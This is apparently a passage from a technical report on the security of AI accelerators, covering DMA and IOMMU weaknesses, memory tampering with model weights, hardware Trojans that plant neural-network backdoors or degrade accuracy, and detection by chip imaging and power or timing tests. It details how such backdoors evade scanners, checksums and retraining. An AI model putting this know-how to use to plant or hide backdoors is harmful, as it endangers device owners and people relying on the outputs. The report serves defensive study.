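Nothing in the study suggests that a vendor planted these weaknesses. They are design mistakes, and the accelerators carried out the commands they received. But if an application can make an accelerator read a certain part of memory, the accelerator must have access to that part, and a malicious accelerator in the same position could read it without any application's help. The study therefore shows the minimum that a malicious chip could reach. Such a chip may reach more, because a Trojan in it could also send requests that no command list can produce.

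The repairs do not carry over as easily to malicious accelerators. A driver that checks command lists offers no protection from an accelerator that ignores them, and such an accelerator would not request confirmation from the processor. The check has to be in a circuit that the accelerator cannot bypass, such as a correctly configured IOMMU.

If the seller of a third-party accelerator block hid a Trojan in it, an IOMMU from another source could confine it. An attacker at the foundry could alter both, because in most phones and cameras they are on the same chip. Even a sound IOMMU has to let the accelerator read its own input, so it can protect the passwords stored on a security camera but not the pictures the accelerator processes.

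### How memory protection has failed before

Switching on the IOMMU is not enough to stop malicious devices, although until 2019 many engineers believed it was. It does block earlier attack tools, which only scanned memory for anything they could reach. Markettos and colleagues, mostly at the University of Cambridge, instead programmed a circuit board to act as an ordinary Intel network card, so that the operating system would load a driver and share memory with it, and then added malicious functions. They also designed versions disguised as a laptop charger, a projector and a docking station.

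The fake card got past the protections of every major desktop operating system they tested, although for different reasons.

| Gap in the protection | System | What the card could reach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOMMU not in use | Windows 7, 8.1, and 10 Home and Pro | All memory | Microsoft enabled it for Thunderbolt devices on new machines from 2018 |
| One table for all devices | macOS | Other connections' network traffic, including decrypted private traffic | Apple blocked a related attack that took control of the machine, but not by separating the tables |
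| Sensitive data on the same page as shared data | FreeBSD | An address that determines which code runs next, giving control of the machine | The project said malicious peripherals were outside its threat model |
| Access left open too long | Linux | Data that the system later stored on the same pages | Linux developers called such problems hard to solve in general |
| A feature that lets devices skip the IOMMU's check | Linux | All memory | Intel disabled the feature in a later version |

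On Linux and FreeBSD, the researchers first had to switch on the IOMMU, which was off by default. The last gap in the table came from another time-saving feature. Some devices can convert addresses themselves and mark their requests as already converted, and the IOMMU then lets those requests through. The fake card reported that it had this feature, Linux enabled it, and the card had unrestricted access. An accelerator that is supposed to request permission before using memory would have the same weakness, since in both cases the protection works only if the device it is meant to control follows the rules.

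In the lecture *Thunderclap*, Watson (2025), one of the original researchers, says the work also led to changes in the USB4 specification. But the main fixes in Windows and Linux covered devices plugged in through Thunderbolt, a fast external connection. Watson says these devices are now trusted less than internal ones. That makes sense for a laptop owner who borrows chargers, but an edge accelerator is usually internal, and a buyer who suspects sabotage is more worried about internal devices.

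Watson also describes a 2017 attack in which Google's Project Zero security team took over the Wi-Fi chip in Android phones and iPhones by sending it malformed network messages, then used the chip's DMA to attack the main processor. Many Android phones were not using an IOMMU. The iPhones were, but the researchers exploited a timing error in how the driver shared data with the chip. The attack shows that a hostile component inside a phone can compromise it even when the phone uses an IOMMU, although a Wi-Fi chip is not an accelerator.

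Attacks on graphics processors followed the same pattern in 2026. Three of them used Rowhammer, which changes stored bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that one, GeForge, changed 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060 card and then took full control of the host computer. GeForge and a similar attack, GDDRHammer, needed the IOMMU to be off, but the third, GPUBreach, worked with it on. According to The Hacker News (2026), GPUBreach's developers first gained control of the graphics processor's memory and then exploited bugs in Nvidia's driver to take over the host. The IOMMU limited where the graphics processor could write, but the driver still handled corrupted data from the areas where writing was allowed.

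### Which protections would confine an accelerator

Markettos and colleagues recommend giving each device its own table, exposing only the data the device needs with the narrowest permissions that work, and removing access completely before the system processes or reuses the memory. GPUBreach and the iPhone attack show that drivers also have to treat everything a device writes as untrusted. This is a lot of work because operating systems contain millions of lines of driver code that assume the hardware is trustworthy. In 2019, Markettos and colleagues knew of no general solution that avoided a serious loss of speed.

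More recent designs try to reduce that loss. Accelerators process large tables of numbers in blocks, so Feng and colleagues designed their checking unit around these blocks. In a prototype, it cut the loss from checking from as much as 20% to almost nothing and added less than 1% to the hardware. However, they designed it to stop malicious programs, and they assume the added circuits can be trusted. If the seller of the accelerator also supplies the checking unit, the buyer still has to trust the seller.

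An IOMMU also can't separate two pieces of data on the same page. Cheng et al. (2025) propose extending CHERI to accelerators. CHERI is a processor design in which each memory reference carries limits that the hardware enforces, so a system can grant access to one image instead of every page that holds part of it.

*FlexServe* (2026) uses the IOMMU already in Arm-based phones to protect a language model and its user's data from a compromised operating system. Secure enclaves have a similar purpose but provide stronger isolation. While the accelerator works on private data, a small monitoring program removes all unprotected memory from the accelerator's IOMMU table, so the accelerator has nowhere to leak the data. Afterwards the monitor reverses this change and returns the accelerator to the operating system. The scheme would only delay a malicious accelerator, which could keep a copy of the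 data in its internal memory and write it out after the switch.

### Changing a model's answers through memory

Access to memory also lets an attacker change an AI system's answers. In October 2026, Eclypsium, a hardware security company, demonstrated this on an Nvidia computing platform. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the researchers altered a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, in the machine's memory. In one test, the altered model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, it advised a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

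The attack went through a data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that handles tasks such as networking for a server. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, by Eclypsium researchers Lyakhov and Michael, had already described how to bypass the start-up checks on Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU and use it for a DMA attack on the server. The October demonstration probably builds on that work.

The attacker generally needs to be on a network that can reach either the DPU or the baseboard management controller, a small computer for managing the server remotely, and certain security settings must be off. The attack then takes less than a minute. Such network access is realistic, since NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's own team found 18 vulnerabilities in the software of such controllers and wrote nine working exploits.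 How often operators leave these settings off is less clear.

Nvidia called the scenarios hypothetical and said they contained nothing new to the industry. Its spokesperson told CNN that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how customers configure and use them. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security instructor who reviewed the findings for CNN, considered them credible and said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks. The two companies do not really contradict each other, because Eclypsium showed what happens when the protections are off and did not claim to have broken them.

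Few edge devices contain a DPU, but any chip that can write to the model's weights could do the same. Checking the model file when the device starts, as Microsoft's scheme does, would not reveal a later change in memory. The operating system can reduce the risk by letting the accelerator read the weights but not change them. This protects the stored copy, but a sabotaged accelerator could still use different numbers in its own calculations.

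## Trojans built into neural network accelerators

An attacker who wants an accelerator to secretly calculate with the wrong weights has to tamper with the chip before it is finished, usually before anyone has trained the network it will run. Most accelerators also run any network their owner loads. A saboteur at the foundry who wants cars to misread stop signs therefore can't tell which of the millions of weights the chip will later process affect stop signs.

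Warnecke, Speith and colleagues point out in *Evil from Within* (2024) that an accelerator does not have enough memory for a whole network. The main processor sends it one piece at a time, and the accelerator does the arithmetic with no record of which network the piece belongs to. A Trojan meant to change one particular answer therefore has to pick the right numbers out of this stream with little help from the chip.

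Attackers can get around the problem if they know the network in advance, can access the device again after its sale, or can tamper with the network or the design software as well as the chip. They can also make the chip less accurate instead of trying to force particular answers. How realistic an attack is depends largely on which of these it requires.

### The first proposals

Two papers from 2018 introduced the idea. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) assumes that the designer has wired a trained network permanently into the chip, so a foundry can read all the weights from the design. The attacker chooses one input and alters a few neurons, the network's basic calculating units, so that the network mislabels that input. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the attack needed to alter only 0.03% of the neurons in one layer on average,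 and it did not show up on the test data. In the paper's example, someone who profits from sales of a drug makes a diagnostic device misdiagnose selected patients.

*Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) gives the attacker more control by assuming that one company supplies both the accelerator and the software that prepares a customer's network for it. The company can then train the network so that one part of it, used alone, gives the attacker's answers, while the complete network works normally. When the Trojan activates, the chip uses only that part. In a test with small photographs, this made the network confuse aeroplanes and cars 92.6% of the time. With the Trojan inactive, the network's accuracy fell only from 91.79% to 91.78%. In a test with faces, the attack worked every time.

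Neither assumption holds for a general-purpose accelerator whose maker never sees the customer's network. Warnecke and colleagues set out to remove this limitation, which they say many later attacks shared.

### A Trojan that the attacker programs after the sale

The attack has four stages. First, someone with access to the chip's design adds a circuit that can replace selected weights as they enter the accelerator. The circuit holds no replacement weights yet, so the chip works correctly in every test. Second, once the chip is in use, in a car for example, the attacker obtains a copy of the network from the device and works out a slightly altered version. Third, the attacker loads the few weights that differ into the chip, perhaps during a routine inspection or through a remote update. Finally, the chip swaps in these weights whenever it runs that network, and runs any other network normally.

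The altered network contains a model backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes a network give an attacker's answer when its input carries a chosen pattern. The car still recognises ordinary stop signs, but it reads a stop sign with the right sticker on it as a right-of-way sign.

Warnecke and colleagues built the Trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, now part of AMD, and ran it on a programmable chip. They replaced 30 weights, and the network misclassified 78.15% of the stop signs that carried the pattern. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%, the same as on an unaltered accelerator. The Trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down.

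The researchers put the 30 changed weights at 0.069% of the total. That percentage seems to be of the last layer alone, which has about 44,000 weights and is the only layer they changed. The 30 weights are a much smaller share of the whole network.

The hardest part was keeping the number of changed weights low, because the Trojan has to store every replacement inside the chip. An earlier method for planting backdoors changed more than 1,000 weights to get a similar effect with a small pattern. The researchers penalised each change while computing the altered network, then dropped the changes that contributed least. They used 30 photographs of stop signs from their own city and did not need the original training data.

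The attack works less well after quantisation, the rounding of weights to 8-bit numbers that accelerators usually do to save time and memory. Before rounding, changing seven weights was enough for a 90% success rate. After rounding, success levelled off at about 83%, even with 40 or more changes. The attack also needs a conspicuous pattern to keep the number of changes small. In the main test, the pattern covered 6.25% of the image, a square a quarter as wide as the picture. With a pattern covering only 1%, the same method needed 617 changes instead of seven.

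The experiment also did not include a hidden channel for loading the 30 weights, which a chip with a fixed circuit would need. The researchers used a programmable chip, whose circuit can be rewritten at any time, and loaded the weights by rewriting it. The 0.24% therefore does not include such a channel. They argue that the attack carries over easily to fixed chips such as Google's, whose architecture is similar. That is plausible for the circuit that swaps the weights, but they have not demonstrated the loading stage on such a chip.

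### Why checking the model file does not help

The usual way to protect a network from tampering is to compute a checksum of its file, a short value that almost certainly changes if the file changes. The device compares this checksum with the expected one before it runs the network. A digital signature works on the same principle and also shows who approved the file.

These checks pass because the file is intact. The Trojan replaces the weights inside the accelerator, after the processor has checked them and sent them on. A second check of the machine's memory could have found the altered weights in Eclypsium's attack, but here it would find the correct weights again. An attestation would also correctly show that the approved software is running with the approved model, but it would not reveal the replacement inside the accelerator.

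Programs that search a network for backdoors also miss these Trojans because they examine the copy outside the chip. The owner could instead monitor the network's internal values while the accelerator runs it, but this takes so much extra work that it defeats the purpose of having an accelerator.

A more promising test is to run the same rounded network in ordinary software and compare its answers with the accelerator's. But the two will agree on nearly all ordinary pictures, so the test has to include pictures with the attacker's pattern, which the owner does not know. Even a disagreement would not reveal the pattern. The owner could also disable the Trojan without detecting it by shuffling the order in which weights enter the accelerator, so that the Trojan replaces the wrong ones or none.

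Warnecke and colleagues conclude that security-critical uses of AI accelerators need a trusted factory, a model the Pentagon had begun to abandon five years earlier.

### HAMLOCK

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) gets around the timing problem by tampering with the network as well as the chip. It splits the backdoor into two halves, neither of which gives wrong answers by itself. In the network, the attacker changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when the pattern is in the image. On the chip, one small circuit monitors those neurons, and when it detects the high values, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer above all the others.

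The attacker here is a manufacturer that receives the customer's neural network to build or configure a chip for it. The customer may have trained the network or downloaded it from a public repository, where the attacker had placed it. If the customer trained it, the manufacturer alters the network after receiving it, and Amgain and colleagues assume that nobody inspects it again. If the chip is general-purpose, the manufacturer's software can assign the altered neurons to the tampered part of the chip.

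The pattern was a three-by-three-pixel square, much smaller than the one in the Xilinx experiment. It covered about 0.02% of the area of the largest images.

| Test images | Success with one altered neuron | Success with three | Largest loss of accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 100% | 0.4 points |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100% | 96.8–97.0% | 1.0 point |
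| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 100% | 93.6–96.0% | 1.8 points |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 100% | 93.0–97.0% | 2.8 points |

Without the tampered chip, the pattern produced the attacker's answer in at most 0.6% of cases. The three-neuron version succeeds less often, but it spreads the change over several layers, which makes it harder to find by inspecting neurons one by one.

The researchers inserted the pattern into image files and did not test how well the attack works on a street, where the camera's angle, distance and focus would distort a patch of nine pixels. An attacker who needs a larger or sturdier pattern would lose some of the advantage over the Xilinx attack.

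An owner who trained the network and kept a copy has one clue, because a 2.8-point fall in accuracy means the chip's answers differ from the copy's on at least 28 of every 1,000 test images. But in the Xilinx experiment, rounding the weights lowered the traffic-sign network's accuracy by about three points even without a Trojan, so a manufacturer could blame the difference on rounding.

### The scanners it passed

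Amgain and colleagues tested the altered network against six tools for finding backdoors. Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that changes a network's answers, and MNTD looks for statistical signs of tampering in the network as a whole. Neither flagged the network in any test. Neural Cleanse missed the pattern because it changes the network's answers only when the network runs on the tampered chip.

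However, both tools also missed the ordinary software-only backdoor used for comparison, so their failure is poor evidence that splitting a backdoor between network and chip makes it harder to find.

Two other tools, IBD-PSC and TED, provide better evidence. They try to tell images with a pattern from clean ones by examining how the network processes them. Such tools are commonly scored by the probability that they rate a random image with the pattern as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both tools scored between 0.89 and 1.0 on the ordinary backdoor but only 0.47 to 0.51 on HAMLOCK. Splitting the backdoor between the network and the chip clearly matters, but the tools also had little chance of detecting HAMLOCK because they examined the network without the tampered chip, where it does nothing wrong.

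Only STRIP and BBCaL, which need only a system's inputs and outputs, were tested on the network and tampered chip together. This test matters most to the owner of a finished device, because the combined system does produce the wrong answers. The tools scored 0.37 to 0.60, close to guessing. But they did almost as badly on the ordinary backdoor, so the low scores may be due more to the tools than to HAMLOCK. Nobody has yet shown how well a good input-and-output test would detect HAMLOCK.

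Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. In this common remedy, the owner trains the network a little further on clean data to make it unlearn the hidden behaviour. The version with one altered neuron still succeeded every time, and the version with three succeeded in about 90% of cases or more. In one trial the owner also retrained with images containing the attacker's pattern, but the network already labelled these correctly, so the training had no error to correct.

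The paper's abstract also calls the hardware half undetectable, but the researchers did not run any hardware detection tests. They produced a gate-level design with commercial software and estimated its size and power use without having a chip made. The added circuits took up at most 0.10% of the chip's area. They used at most 0.05% of the total power in two of the three accelerators and up to 3.39% in the third. The Trojan used the same amount of power in all three, but its share was higher in the third because that accelerator used very little power overall.

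The paper calls the Trojan undetectable because testers could not try enough inputs to activate its circuits, and because differences this small disappear among the normal variations between chips. Both arguments are reasonable, and the first follows from how rarely the triggers occur. But whether a tester could notice 3.39% more power depends on how much Trojan-free chips of the same type vary and on whether the tester has one to compare. The paper measured neither, so it did not establish that the Trojan is undetectable.

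Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, has since recommended two defences in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*: inspecting the manufactured silicon and monitoring the network's internal behaviour while it runs. Bhunia also expects the method of detecting the pattern to work for large language models, which the group is now studying. The published results cover only image recognition.

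### A doctored model on an honest chip

Networks can also behave differently on two chips when neither contains a Trojan. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order of the additions, which differs between processors. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*. A calculation whose exact result is 1 gave about 0.99999994 on one Nvidia processor and 0.99999905 on another.

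Such differences are normally harmless, but an attacker who can alter the network can move a chosen image so close to the border between two answers that the rounding determines which answer it gets. In tests on pairs of Nvidia processors, this attack succeeded in at least 94% of attempts, except for one network on two processors that calculated identically. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their normal performance. Each alteration affected only a few images chosen in advance, and the success rate fell as the number of images increased.

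Möller and colleagues found this backdoor much easier to remove than HAMLOCK. A single step of further training on clean data disabled about 94% of the backdoors in one type of network and nearly all in the other two. The work still matters for testing edge devices, because developers often test a network on a powerful computer and then install it on a small accelerator. A network that answers correctly on the computer may answer wrongly on the accelerator, even if the chip contains no Trojan.

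### Through the design software

FINN is an open-source program that converts a trained network into a circuit for a programmable chip. Many of its users could not design such a circuit themselves, so they rely on FINN to do it faithfully. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) altered the program so that it added a Trojan to the circuits it produced. The attacker could be a dishonest developer or anyone who can change a component FINN uses.

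This avoids the timing problem because FINN runs only after the network exists. The attacker does not need to see the network or its training data. The Trojan sits at the end of the circuit, where every classification network produces a score for each possible answer. It raises one score, lowers one, or swaps two, either once every set number of images or on every image from a certain image onward.

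The researchers tested all six combinations on two networks using a real chip. In the worst case, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 92.96% to 10.12% because the Trojan forced the same answer for every image, which is right about one time in ten. The mildest version lowered accuracy by only 0.90 percentage points.

When the Trojan acts on one image in *N*, the accuracy to expect is

(1 − 1/*N*) × *a* + (1/*N*) × *b*,

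where *a* is the normal accuracy and *b* is the accuracy while the Trojan is active. With *N* = 5, *a* = 92.96% and *b* = 10.12%, this gives 76.4%, and the researchers measured 76.2%. An attacker can therefore choose the loss fairly precisely by choosing *N*. With *N* = 100, the loss would be about 0.8 points, which an owner could easily put down to the conversion.

FINN's own check compares the circuit's output with the original network's. It uses a single image and resets the circuit each time, so a counter that has to reach five never gets past one. The check would miss the Trojan no matter how often the user ran the check.

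This is a gap in FINN, but it is easy to close for the Trojans in the experiment. Running a few dozen images in a row without a reset would have revealed the worst of them. If a Trojan waits for a larger count of images, the test takes longer but may still be practical. The digit-reading chip processed 737,655 images a second, so it would reach a count of one billion in about 23 minutes. The chip for small photographs processed 1,995 a second and would need almost six days. An attacker could choose a count too high for any test to reach, but then the Trojan might never activate in a device that restarts every night and loses its count.

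The Trojan was also larger than the others. It used up to 6.71% more of the chip's basic logic elements in the digit reader and up to 2.50% more in the other network. Power use stayed within 9 milliwatts of the original circuit's, and in the digit reader the Trojan versions used slightly less. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that measurements of size and power would hardly reveal it. A user who obtained a clean copy of FINN from another source and built the circuit with both copies would have a better chance of detecting the Trojan, because the altered program writes extra code for the last layer.

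### Slow loss of accuracy

A backdoor has to produce a particular wrong answer at a particular time. An attacker who only wants a competitor's product to perform poorly, or an enemy's sensors to get gradually worse, needs much less control over the errors. Li and colleagues already listed a small loss of accuracy among the possible aims in 2018.

Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues, in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* (2026), looked for the weights that do the most damage when altered. If *L* is the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, then changing a weight *w* by a small amount Δ*w* changes the loss by approximately

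(∂*L*/∂*w*) × Δ*w*.

The weights with the largest derivatives are the best targets. In tests on a small network in a programmable chip, six Trojans that gradually alter such weights eventually reduced accuracy to as low as 15.2%, a drop of up to 83.6 percentage points. The Trojans added about 0.30% more logic and increased power use by less than 0.025 watts.

An IEEE summary of the work explains that such a decline is harder to notice than a sudden failure because the device still appears to work. The owner may also attribute it to a dirty lens or new kinds of traffic sign. An owner can check for it by running the same stored images through the device every month. Any change in the answers means that the network or the chip has changed, so the owner does not need to know the right answers. Designers can also use the ranking of weights to decide which ones to protect first.

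The attack in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* requires the attacker to know the network. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes one that needs neither this knowledge nor an added circuit. Transistors slow down with use, at a rate that depends on the signals they receive. A dishonest foundry or seller of circuit blocks could swap the inputs of some of the chip's adders. The sums stay the same, because *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, but certain transistors wear out sooner. Eventually these adders become too slow to finish in time, and the chip uses wrong results.

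Functional tests at the factory would find no errors, because a new chip does not make any. Manufacturers add a safety margin to allow for ageing, so accuracy stays roughly constant at first and starts to fall when the margin is used up. In simulations, image-recognition networks lost 51% of their accuracy on average after four years. The loss was 26% for a network that classifies chemical compounds and 14% for a language model.

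These figures depend on the simulated margin, which covered only four years of normal ageing. An eight-year margin would delay the failure, and an owner who noticed the failure could probably recover some of the lost accuracy by running the chip more slowly. No one has tried the attack on a real chip, and doing so would require years of use or an accelerated ageing test.

Under the NSA's scheme, threats that merely degrade performance count only at Level 3, the highest level, so almost any owner of an ordinary edge device could ignore them.

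### What each attacker needs

The attacks differ more in what they demand of the attacker than in the size of the circuit.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | All the weights, before manufacture | The chip's design or the foundry | A wrong answer for one chosen input |
| Li and colleagues | The network and how to train it | The accelerator and the software that prepares networks for it | Swapped answers or a false identification |
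| Warnecke and colleagues | The weights, once the device is in use | The chip's design or the foundry, and later the device | A chosen wrong answer when a pattern is present |
| Amgain and colleagues | All the weights | The chip's design or the foundry, and the network | A chosen wrong answer when a pattern is present |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Nothing about the network | The design software | Wrong answers after a set number of images |
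| Grimsholm and colleagues | The weights | A stage of the chip's design or manufacture | Gradual loss of accuracy |
| Heidary and Joardar | Nothing about the network | The foundry or a circuit block | Loss of accuracy after some years |

Warnecke and colleagues admit that their attacker needs considerable resources, which they think governments and multinational companies have. The attacker can alter the chip years before loading the backdoor, and the people who alter it do not have to know what others will use it for. A government could put the same dormant circuit into every car of one model and load a backdoor into only a few of them. This flexibility makes the attack worth the effort for an intelligence service, but for few others.

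HAMLOCK needs fewer separate operations because one dishonest manufacturer can carry out all of them. Companies that order a custom chip for a particular network have to give the manufacturer a good deal of information about it. But a manufacturer that carried out such an attack would risk its entire business, and there is little evidence that this has happened. The paper cites Skorobogatov and Woods's study of the ProASIC3 as documenting a backdoor in a military chip, but that function turned out to be the maker's own test interface.

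FINN-Tro is probably the easiest attack to carry out, because one person with access to a program can do it without an accomplice in a factory, and open-source projects accept contributions from strangers. But the attacker cannot choose which image gets the wrong answer, or tell when a particular device will reach the count that triggers the Trojan.

An attacker could also put an ordinary backdoor into the network and leave the chip alone, which is much easier than any of these backdoor attacks. This works against any owner who does not scan the network or check where it came from. Hiding part of the backdoor in the chip is only worthwhile if the owner does both carefully, as an air force might but a shop with a few cameras probably would not.

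## Looking for Trojans in designs and finished chips

An owner who suspects the foundry can take a chip apart, photograph its circuit with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design file. This method doesn't require guessing the trigger, so a Trojan with a 64-bit trigger is no harder to find than one with an 8-bit trigger. The comparison works only if the altered part of the circuit looks different from the design.

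### The Bochum experiment

To measure how often it does, Puschner, Moos and colleagues split into two groups for *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). The red team introduced changes, and the blue team searched for them without knowing what or where they were. They had both the finished chips and the design files because Moos had designed the four chips himself. The chips were manufactured in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes, where a smaller number means a newer process with smaller transistors.

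Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that Moos altered the design files because nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip. This doesn't affect the comparison, because the chip and the file differ either way. Moos made ten changes at random positions in each file. Four imitated an added logic cell by showing a filler cell, which only pads a gap in the layout, where the chip had working logic. The other six imitated swapping one logic cell for another. In total, the changes affected 40 of 3,410,580 cells, or about one in 85,000.

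The cells are in the lowest layer of a chip, beneath all the wiring, so the blue team reached them from the back. They ground the chip down with a milling machine, etched away silicon with a chemical and took several thousand images with a scanning electron microscope. Software joined the images into one picture of each chip. Small errors in the joining distorted the pictures into slight trapezoids, and the team had to correct this distortion before the cells lined up with the design file.

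A program cut out the image of each cell and checked it. Where the file showed filler, the program looked for vias, the vertical connectors between a cell and the wiring, which appear as bright spots. Vias there suggested that someone had added a logic cell. Where the file showed a logic cell, the program compared the image with a reference picture of the same type of cell and flagged it if the two differed too much. Because some types look so alike, the team also compared the positions of the vias alone.

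| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms. That number is tolerable because a person has to check 554 pictures instead of 3.4 million. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms, and a clean room would prevent many of those.

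The three misses are more worrying. All were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, the newest of the four, and many AI accelerators use even newer processes. Puschner and colleagues suggested that a better microscope or better software might find such changes.

They also concluded that the method scales to large chips, which is more plausible for the computing than for the imaging. The microscope needed about 36 hours to image 0.96 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip. At that rate, one microscope would need about 156 days to image a chip of 100 square millimetres, although several could share the work.

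### Swaps that look identical

The red team chose its changes at random, but a real attacker would choose more carefully. Dorschel and colleagues reexamined the same images to find which cells an attacker could swap without anyone seeing the difference.

They averaged 50 images of each type of cell to remove noise, then scored every pair of types that had the same width but different functions. The score is the fraction of vias that line up when one cell is laid over the other, so a score of 1 means the patterns are identical. In their example, 12 of the 16 vias in two OR cells line up, for a score of 0.75.

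The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. It also reduced false alarms about replaced cells from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip and from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip. But on the 65-nanometre chip, these false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because bright flaws in the images looked like vias. The researchers recommend using the old and new methods together.

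They also found pairs of cells that neither method can tell apart. Five pairs in the 28-nanometre cell library scored 1, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nanometres. Most of these pairs contain cells that do opposite things, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the signal on unchanged. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not help, because the via patterns are identical. The researchers expect newer processes to have more such pairs, though they had only one library as new as 28 nanometres.

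The researchers designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor core, to show what an attacker could do with such swaps. Two swaps in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the circuit that checks a program's privileges approve every request. Any program could then read passwords and keys that only the operating system should be able to read. The researchers never had the altered processor manufactured. The backdoor has no trigger, so a test in which an ordinary program attempts a forbidden operation would expose it. Hiding it behind a trigger would take significantly more swaps.

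The remedy adds little to a chip's size or power use if the designer applies it before manufacture. Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use any of the nine cell types that make up the five identical-looking 28-nanometre pairs. The resulting processor was 0.013% larger and used 0.022% more power. A saboteur at the foundry could still insert the banned cells, but they would look different from the cells they replaced.

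### Changing the silicon instead of the cell

An attacker with more control over the factory can insert a Trojan without changing the shape of any cell. Chip makers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to determine how each transistor conducts. Putting the wrong dopant in a few places can fix a gate's output at 0 or 1 while leaving the wiring and vias in place, so the Bochum comparison would not detect the change.

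Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues described such Trojans in 2013. One of their examples weakened a random number generator. Its output still looked random, but an attacker could guess keys made with it. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can make differences in doping visible. Dorschel and colleagues cite both works and accept that such imaging could expose Trojans their own method misses. But they expect good images of an entire chip to be difficult and expensive to get. The expense probably makes sense only for systems at the NSA's highest assurance level.

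### What a comparison with the design cannot settle

Preparing a chip for the microscope destroys it, so the owner can inspect only a sample and has to assume that the other chips are the same. This is a reasonable assumption if the foundry altered the masks, because every chip made with them has the same change. It is weaker if someone exchanged a few chips later. If a fraction *f* of the chips contains a Trojan and the owner inspects *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

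1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

With *f* = 1%, inspecting ten chips gives a chance of about 10%. The owner would have to destroy 230 chips to reach 90%.

Methods that leave the chip intact cannot yet replace the microscope. Dorschel and colleagues report that X-ray imaging at the necessary resolution needs a particle accelerator, and that infrared imaging shows too little detail.

The comparison also cannot reveal a Trojan that was already in the design file, so Puschner and colleagues had to assume that Trojans could be inserted only during manufacture or transport. The buyer of a standard accelerator seldom has the design file to compare the chip against.

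### Measuring power and timing

Measuring a chip's power use and timing does not damage it, so an owner can test every chip this way. A Trojan's gates draw some current, and a wire connected to them takes slightly longer to change from 0 to 1. The tester looks for chips that use more power or respond more slowly than they should.

The tester usually needs some chips that are free of Trojans, known as golden chips, to know what is normal. An owner could obtain them by measuring a few chips and then taking those apart to check them against the design. But no two chips are exactly alike, because manufacturing leaves small differences between transistors. Repeating a measurement reduces instrument noise but not the differences between chips.

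In an invented example, the power use of clean chips has a standard deviation of 2%, and the tester sets the alarm threshold so that 1% of clean chips fail. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the threshold is 4.7% above the average. A Trojan that adds 3.39% to a chip's power use, the highest figure for HAMLOCK, would set off the alarm in about 26% of altered chips. One that adds 0.05% would set it off in 1.07%, barely above the 1% rate for clean chips.

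Testers can improve these odds with inputs that make the Trojan's gates switch, since a gate that never switches draws very little current, but they need the design to find such inputs. *COVERT* (2026) points out that most of these methods require both golden chips and access to the design, and that a buyer of standard commercial parts has neither.

Without a golden chip, testers can compare a chip with itself. *Hardware trojan detection by symmetry breaking in path delays* (Yoshimizu, 2014) proposes comparing symmetric paths, which many circuits contain and which should have the same delay. A Trojan attached to only one of the paths makes their delays differ. This method avoids the problem of differences between chips, but transistors also vary within a chip. An attacker who knows about the test could add the same load to both paths.

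### Circuits that the tests never use

Finding a Trojan before manufacture is easier in one respect, because engineers can read the design and simulate it as often as they like. But they still have to decide which of many thousands of wires to suspect. *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced a method called unused circuit identification (UCI). Its premise is that a saboteur must keep a Trojan from affecting any output during testing, or the tests would expose it. UCI therefore searches for circuitry that has no effect on those outputs.

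UCI lists every pair of wires where a signal can travel from one to the other. It then simulates the engineers' ordinary tests and deletes a pair as soon as its two wires carry different values. If a pair remains at the end, the logic between its wires never changed the signal during the tests, so a plain wire could have replaced it.

Most designs also contain legitimate circuits that the tests miss, so deleting everything suspicious could break the chip. The researchers' system, BlueChip, replaces the suspicious logic with a wire and a circuit that interrupts the processor if the missing logic would have made a difference. Software then works out the correct result another way. BlueChip stopped all three Trojans that the team built into Leon3, an open-source processor, but the program could not continue after one of them.

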